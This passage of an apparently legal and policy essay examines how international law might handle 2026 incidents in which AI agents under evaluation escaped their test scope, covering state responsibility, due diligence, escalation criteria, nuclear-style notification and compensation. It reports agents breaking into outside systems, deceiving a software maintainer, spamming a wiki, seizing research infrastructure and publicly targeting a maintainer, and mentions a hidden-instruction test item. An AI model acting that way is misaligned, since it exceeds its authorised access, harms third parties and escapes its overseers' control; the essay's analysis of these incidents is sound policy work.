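| OpenAI's internal test | OpenAI (US) | OpenAI (US) | US | Hugging Face (US); Modal customer and Organization 1 (not public) |
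| Tests at Irregular | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta (US) | Irregular (Israel) | Not public | PyPI (US); companies that agents broke into (not public) |
| AISI's test | Anthropic, OpenAI (US), for the models that went out of scope | AISI (UK) | Not public | GitHub and a student (US); project maintainer (not public) |
| Mythos Preview's posts | Anthropic (US) | Anthropic (US) | Not public | Several websites (not public) |
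| Kimi K3's download | Moonshot AI (China) | Frontier Security (US) | Not public | GitHub (US), unharmed |
| OpenAI's agents outside the July test | OpenAI (US) | OpenAI (US) | Not public | A wiki (Germany); a government portal (Australia) |

The most damaging intrusion may have been largely domestic, since OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies. The cases that certainly crossed a border did less harm.

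Developers have good reasons to withhold victims' names, but they could publish each victim's country without identifying anyone. A government can't raise a case with another government if it doesn't know that one of its own companies was a victim.

### Britain's responsibility for AISI's agents

The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) set out the basic rules. The Commission is a United Nations body of legal experts, and courts treat many of these articles as customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

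Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, including a government department, is an act of that state. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* notes that AISI operates within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI's decisions to open the internet connection and switch off the classifiers were therefore acts of the United Kingdom.

The agents' own actions are less straightforward to attribute to Britain, because AISI had authorised attacks only on the simulated networks. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for what its officials do in an official capacity, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. An AI agent is not an official, so the article fits only by analogy. But that probably wouldn't let Britain escape attribution, because an agent run by a government body is that body's tool, and using it is the body's own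 conduct.

Scholars disagree about whether the existing rules of state responsibility are adequate for AI. Jaemin Lee, quoted in Verfassungsblog (2024), considers the question unsettled because AI systems may come to act beyond their owners' knowledge or control. The post itself argues that the rules are adequate, and Magdalena Pacholska, writing about military AI, also finds no issues unique to AI in the law of state responsibility. Lee's objection would in any case be weak here, because AISI chose the model, the prompt and the connection, and ended every run within an hour of the alert.

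Ciaran Martin, in *Control. Ownership. Perspective*, compares the case with two cyberattacks of 2017. Western governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya, although both attacks spread to victims who were probably not the intended targets. Martin concludes that whoever owns an agent is responsible for it. The comparison supports attribution, but it is limited because North Korea and Russia had set out to attack someone and AISI had not. The accusations were also political statements, not court judgments.

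International law has no general rule that a breach requires damage, according to a United Nations text of the Commission's commentary. Whether damage matters depends on the obligation, so Britain can't rely simply on the attack's failure. It also can't rely on having complied with British law, because Article 3 makes domestic legality irrelevant.

A state breaches the rule against intervention only if it coerces another state over something that the other is entitled to decide for itself. Agents that deceived a software maintainer did not coerce a state. A claim would therefore have to rest on sovereignty, and states disagree about what sovereignty prohibits online. France considers that another state may breach French sovereignty by penetrating French systems without authorisation. Britain has argued since 2018 that there is no separate rule on sovereignty for cyber activity. The United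 States has said that a remote operation on computers abroad is not in itself a violation.

The agents' acts are thus probably attributable to Britain, but the American government would have trouble complaining about them without abandoning its own position. The maintainer's government might take a different view, but even then, as far as anyone knows, the agents never got into the maintainer's computer. The best evidence that they got into any computer is the code that ran in GitHub's containers, and the country where those machines were located is not public.

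### What states owe for their private companies

The conduct of OpenAI and Irregular would be attributable to the United States or Israel if either government had directed or controlled the tests, but there is no sign of that. It is not attributable to them merely because the companies are based there. The states can still be responsible if they failed in their own duty to take care, which lawyers call due diligence. Two older cases are the usual starting point on this duty.

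In the Trail Smelter case, fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia damaged farmland and forest across the border in Washington state. An arbitration tribunal held in 1941 that no state may allow the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It also imposed limits on the smelter and required instruments to record its emissions. But Canada had already agreed to pay for proven damage, so the case is weaker authority against a state that denies any duty.

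The Corfu Channel case concerned mines that killed more than 40 British sailors in Albanian waters in 1946. The International Court of Justice didn't establish who laid them. It found that Albania must have known about the minefield, because Albania closely watched the channel, and that it should have warned approaching ships. A state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

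A claim based on Corfu Channel would probably fail for the July intrusion. OpenAI itself recognized the link only after the intrusion had ended, and there is no public sign that the American government knew earlier or that Israel knew about the open connections at Irregular.

A broader version of the duty would cover a state that doesn't know about a danger because it has no rules for discovering such dangers. The International Law Commission (2001) cites two precedents in its commentary on transboundary harm. The Alabama arbitration of 1872 concerned warships that British yards had supplied to the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Britain argued that it owed only the care governments normally take in their domestic affairs, but the tribunal disagreed and faulted it for overlooking a duty to amend inadequate laws. In 1986, after pollution from the company Sandoz reached the Rhine,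 the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry adequately.

Germany could make a similar argument about the wiki that OpenAI's agents took over. Chatham House points out that American approval windows for new models were voluntary, and that the Hugging Face incident happened in a private research environment before any window opened. The United States could reply that nobody had foreseen the danger. The Commission accepts that a state doesn't bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences, but it expects states to keep looking for activities that have become dangerous. The American defence would be much weaker for an incident in 2027.

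International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence, causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) argues for judging state responsibility by effects, causation and reasonable foreseeability instead of intent. This test seems workable for accidents, because investigators can establish when a tester or government was warned but may never agree on what an agent intended.

France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan accept that states have a binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace. The United States, Britain and Israel doubt that it is binding there. Every tester in the table is based in one of those three states, so a victim's government would first have to persuade the tester's government that the duty exists.

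According to *A general obligation of due diligence in international law* (EJIL: Talk!, 2024), the claim that states have a due diligence duty covering every kind of activity originated in academic initiatives on cyberspace. Just Security says states arguably owe a duty of due diligence over AI agents developed or deployed on their territory, including towards companies and individuals abroad, whether the harm comes from misuse or malfunction. That duty would cover evaluation accidents well, but many versions of it apply only to serious consequences, and 18,000 unwanted posts on a wiki probably don't qualify as serious.

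### Why the rules on transboundary harm fit badly

The Commission also adopted *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), which apply to lawful but risky activities such as running a chemical plant. A state must require prior authorisation for such an activity and an assessment of the harm it could cause abroad. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the state must notify the states likely to be affected and wait up to six months for their response before deciding whether to authorise the activity. In an emergency, the state must warn them without delay.

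Some of this law fits the incidents well. Harm is "significant" if it is more than detectable, even if it isn't serious. Risk is objective, so an activity can be risky even if the people running it don't realise it. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake. AISI's open connection became riskier in a similar way when the models became better at hacking.

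The definition of risk combines probability with magnitude, and excludes activities with only a very low probability of significant harm. For AI evaluations, it matters whether the "activity" is one run or a whole testing programme. Anthropic's first review found harm in about 1 run in 23,500. If each run carried that small risk independently, 141,006 runs would have more than a 99% chance of producing at least one break-in. The programme is the sensible unit because a government would authorise a tester, not each run.

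The main obstacle is that the articles cover only harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences". The Commission explains that the harm must follow from the activity's physical qualities by a law of nature, as when fumes drift from a smelter. Copied source code and a false identity on GitHub don't fit that description. One could argue that every intrusion changes the physical state of a computer, and that the Commission wanted the limit mainly to exclude harm from monetary and economic policy. Those arguments might succeed if an agent shut down a hospital's equipment, but they are unlikely to succeed for the theft of credentials, which was the typical harm in 2026.

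Even without that limit, the procedure would be hard to follow, because an agent on the internet could reach a computer in almost any country, whereas a smelter's neighbours are known in advance. A six-month wait would also be unworkable for testing companies that have only days to deliver results. If Israelis plan a test that runs on machines in a third country, that country may bear the main duty under the Commission's rule that territorial jurisdiction prevails, although its government may know nothing about the test.

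The articles have not become a treaty, according to the United Nations page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015. Their most useful parts for AI testing are the requirements for risk assessment and emergency warning. States could adopt both without agreeing on what counts as a physical consequence.

### When an incident should trigger an international response

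*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs attention beyond one country. An assessor works through them in order and reaches one of three results: escalate, which mobilises an international response; alert, which provides information or support; or discard. The table applies the criteria to two of the 2026 cases, using facts that have since become public.

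| Criterion | Hugging Face intrusion | Package on PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a causal factor? | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Is the system in scope? | Yes, since no field is excluded | Yes |
| 3. Is there an immediate trigger (help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of a dangerous model's weights, or loss of developer control)? | Arguable, on loss of control | Probably not |
| 4. Is it part of a pattern? | Yes, with the agents' other intrusions | Yes, if a related case falls within the time window |
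| 5. Is the harm of a recognised kind, and at least level 4 of 5? | Recognised, but probably level 3 | Recognised, but probably level 2 or 3 |
| 6. Does containing it need international coordination? | Probably not, on the known facts | Yes while the package was online, not afterwards |
| 7. Does irreversible harm have consequences abroad? | Possibly | No evidence |
| 8. Was it a near miss that revealed a wider weakness? | Yes | Yes |
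| Likely result | Escalate provisionally, later perhaps alert | Alert |

The third criterion is the hardest to apply to the Hugging Face case. It is met when the developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene in, correct or shut down a system or network of agents. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time, but for nine days it didn't know they needed stopping. On 19 July agents also took control of parts of its research infrastructure. An assessor would escalate at once if they stressed the word "confirmed", but not if they considered only whether a way to shut the agents down existed.

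The seventh criterion uses a measure of irreversibility, *D*, which runs from 0 (everything can be restored) to 1 (nothing can). The assessor estimates it separately for stopping the harm, regaining control, restoring the technical state and restoring the wider social state. Because these values are rarely known at first, Gomez and colleagues base the initial decision on the worst case consistent with the first reports. Hugging Face could replace its passwords and rebuild its machines, so *D* is near 0 for both. But nobody can recall private data that an agent copied into a public dataset once a stranger has downloaded it. Until someone established whose data it was and where the owners lived, the cautious choice would be to escalate.

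The PyPI package probably justified escalation while it was online, because it could spread to any country and an American registry had to act to remove it during a test that an Israeli company was running. But PyPI removed the package before any international meeting could have taken place, so a direct message to PyPI would have been far more useful.

Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten earlier incidents, of which five led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no action. One alert, which resembles AISI's case, concerned a coding agent that had researched and publicly targeted a maintainer who rejected its code. The other concerned an exposed database with about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million login tokens. By that standard, an alert seems about right for most of the 2026 incidents.

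The time windows need adjusting. Gomez and colleagues count incidents with a shared technical cause as a pattern only if they occur within about 30 days, because they expect shared infrastructure to cause failures in quick succession. At Irregular, that window would have separated the January break-in from those that began in April. The EU's rule for financial firms, which they cite as a precedent, groups related incidents over six months and would have grouped these together.

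The proposal would also make reporting mandatory, on the ground that developers usually see a danger first and have the least incentive to report it. But Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, so victims should be able to start the process too. The proposal doesn't specify which institution would receive an escalation, and without one, even a correct classification could not be escalated.

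### What the nuclear convention offers

The closest model for such an institution is the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April that year, and the outside world learned of it two days later, after a Swedish power station detected radiation. States had adopted the convention by September. If an accident releases or is likely to release radioactive material that could affect safety in another country, the state concerned must immediately notify the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the nature, time and exact location of the accident, and send further details as they become available. Every member names a contact point that others can reach at any time.

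Outsiders also discovered the German wiki case before OpenAI admitted it, so AI testing has a similar need for such a rule. Three of the rule's features would transfer well: the duty to notify starts when harm is possible rather than proven, the first notice is short, and the contacts are set up before an accident.

States license nuclear reactors and know where they are, but they may not know about a private hacking test. A notification treaty for AI tests would therefore work only if domestic law made testers report to their own government and that government then passed on the warning, perhaps through the national emergency response teams. Predicting who is at risk is also harder, because wind carries radiation to neighbouring countries first, while an AI agent can attack a target anywhere. The treaty would have to let the tester identify victims from its logs and notify their governments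 one by one.

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident does not impose fines, and it lets states choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. States would probably want the same exception for AI tests by their military and intelligence agencies, which are among the bodies most likely to run powerful hacking agents.

### Compensation between countries

Even when notice is given, someone must still pay for the clean-up. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) surveys how other fields compensate people harmed across borders, but it doesn't propose a specific institution for AI.

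Nuclear liability is the most developed example. Under the Paris Convention, the operator of a reactor is liable without proof of fault, and victims claim from the operator alone, which lawyers call channelling. The money comes in three layers, with at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states together, €1.5 billion in all. Tran's other main example is the no-fault scheme for injuries from COVID-19 vaccines, which covered people in countries with weak courts or insurance markets.

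No known loss from an AI evaluation comes close to using up the first €700 million, so the upper layers would not have been used in 2026. They would be needed only if an agent caused a disaster, for example by spreading through hospitals in several countries. Tran places accidents with identifiable victims and measurable losses among those that private insurance handles best, and most known cases fit that description.

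Channelling liability to a single operator would help more, since the victims at Irregular would not have had to work out whether the tester or the developer was to blame. But someone has to decide who counts as the operator. Tran warns that a small AI company, unlike a reactor operator, often can't absorb large losses. For a hacking test, that is a reason to hold the developer liable rather than a small testing company. Germany and Austria objected to channelling in the nuclear negotiations because it shields other careless parties. The developer should therefore be able to recover its costs from a tester that was at fault.

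The nuclear rules also direct claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. If the same rule applied to AI evaluations, a German victim might have to sue in an American court because the agents ran there. A fund that accepts claims online would serve victims of small intrusions better.

Tran finds that few scholars support schemes paid for entirely by the state, because companies would keep the profits while the public covered the losses. The exception is where a government is closely involved in the risky activity, as in AISI's test. Britain could promise to compensate people abroad whom its own tests harm, without waiting for a treaty or admitting a breach. The United States set a precedent in a much graver case in 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb proved about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted and fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat.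 The United States paid Japan $2 million the next year and left legal liability open.

### What the network of institutes does

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together the government bodies that test AI, and their joint work shows that they can agree on methods. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes tests of AI agents by participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led one on hacking.

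The Singapore-led part included 158 tasks, such as finding a fake passport or reading a file that contained a hidden instruction to send money to a stranger. The agents had only synthetic tools, so when one "sent" an email or a payment, the software returned a plausible response and nothing left the test. Seah and colleagues accept that this made the exercise somewhat less realistic, but it helped them avoid unanticipated real-world effects.

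The exercise was meant to improve testing methods, not to settle what members owe each other when a test goes wrong. It is unclear whether the network or any government has agreed rules since August 2026 on containing tests, notifying each other or sharing contacts. The network would be a natural place to agree such rules, since its members already test models together. Under a modest first agreement, each institute could name someone its counterparts can reach at any hour. If an institute discovered that one of its tests, or a private test it had learned of, had reached a computer in another member's country, it would tell its counterpart there the same day. Each institute could also refuse to commission tests from companies that don't meet a common standard of isolation.

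### Rivalry between the United States and China

China is not a member of the network. On 17 July President Xi Jinping promoted a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Chatham House describes as a counterweight to American influence over global AI rules. A warning system that included only one side's partners would not connect the United States and China, the two countries between which a misunderstanding could do the most damage.

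Martin recalls that the security expert Bruce Schneier asked what sort of international crisis would have followed if a Chinese model had attacked Hugging Face. If the traffic had come from a laboratory in China, American officials might well have assumed that the Chinese government was behind it. They would have had some grounds for this, because a runaway test can leave traces very similar to those of a deliberate attack, and one of the incidents that Gomez and colleagues reviewed was an espionage campaign in which a group linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code.

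A model's country of origin is also poor evidence of who is responsible, as the American test of Kimi K3 showed. A ban on Chinese models would not have stopped the Hugging Face intrusion, in which an American company ran its own models. Chatham House makes this point in criticizing policies that focus on who may have AI and ignore what the AI does.

Rivalry also discourages states from notifying each other. A state that reports an accident may reveal that one of its companies has a model able to find unknown flaws, and the other side may suspect that the accident is a cover story. Tran expects such mistrust to make agreements on liability difficult and to encourage states to leave harm abroad uncompensated. A narrower agreement on notice seems more realistic, because a state could begin by reporting only that the activity was an accident, which addresses it came from and whether it had stopped.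 The United States and the Soviet Union made a comparable agreement in 1971 to tell each other immediately about any accident that risked detonating a nuclear weapon.
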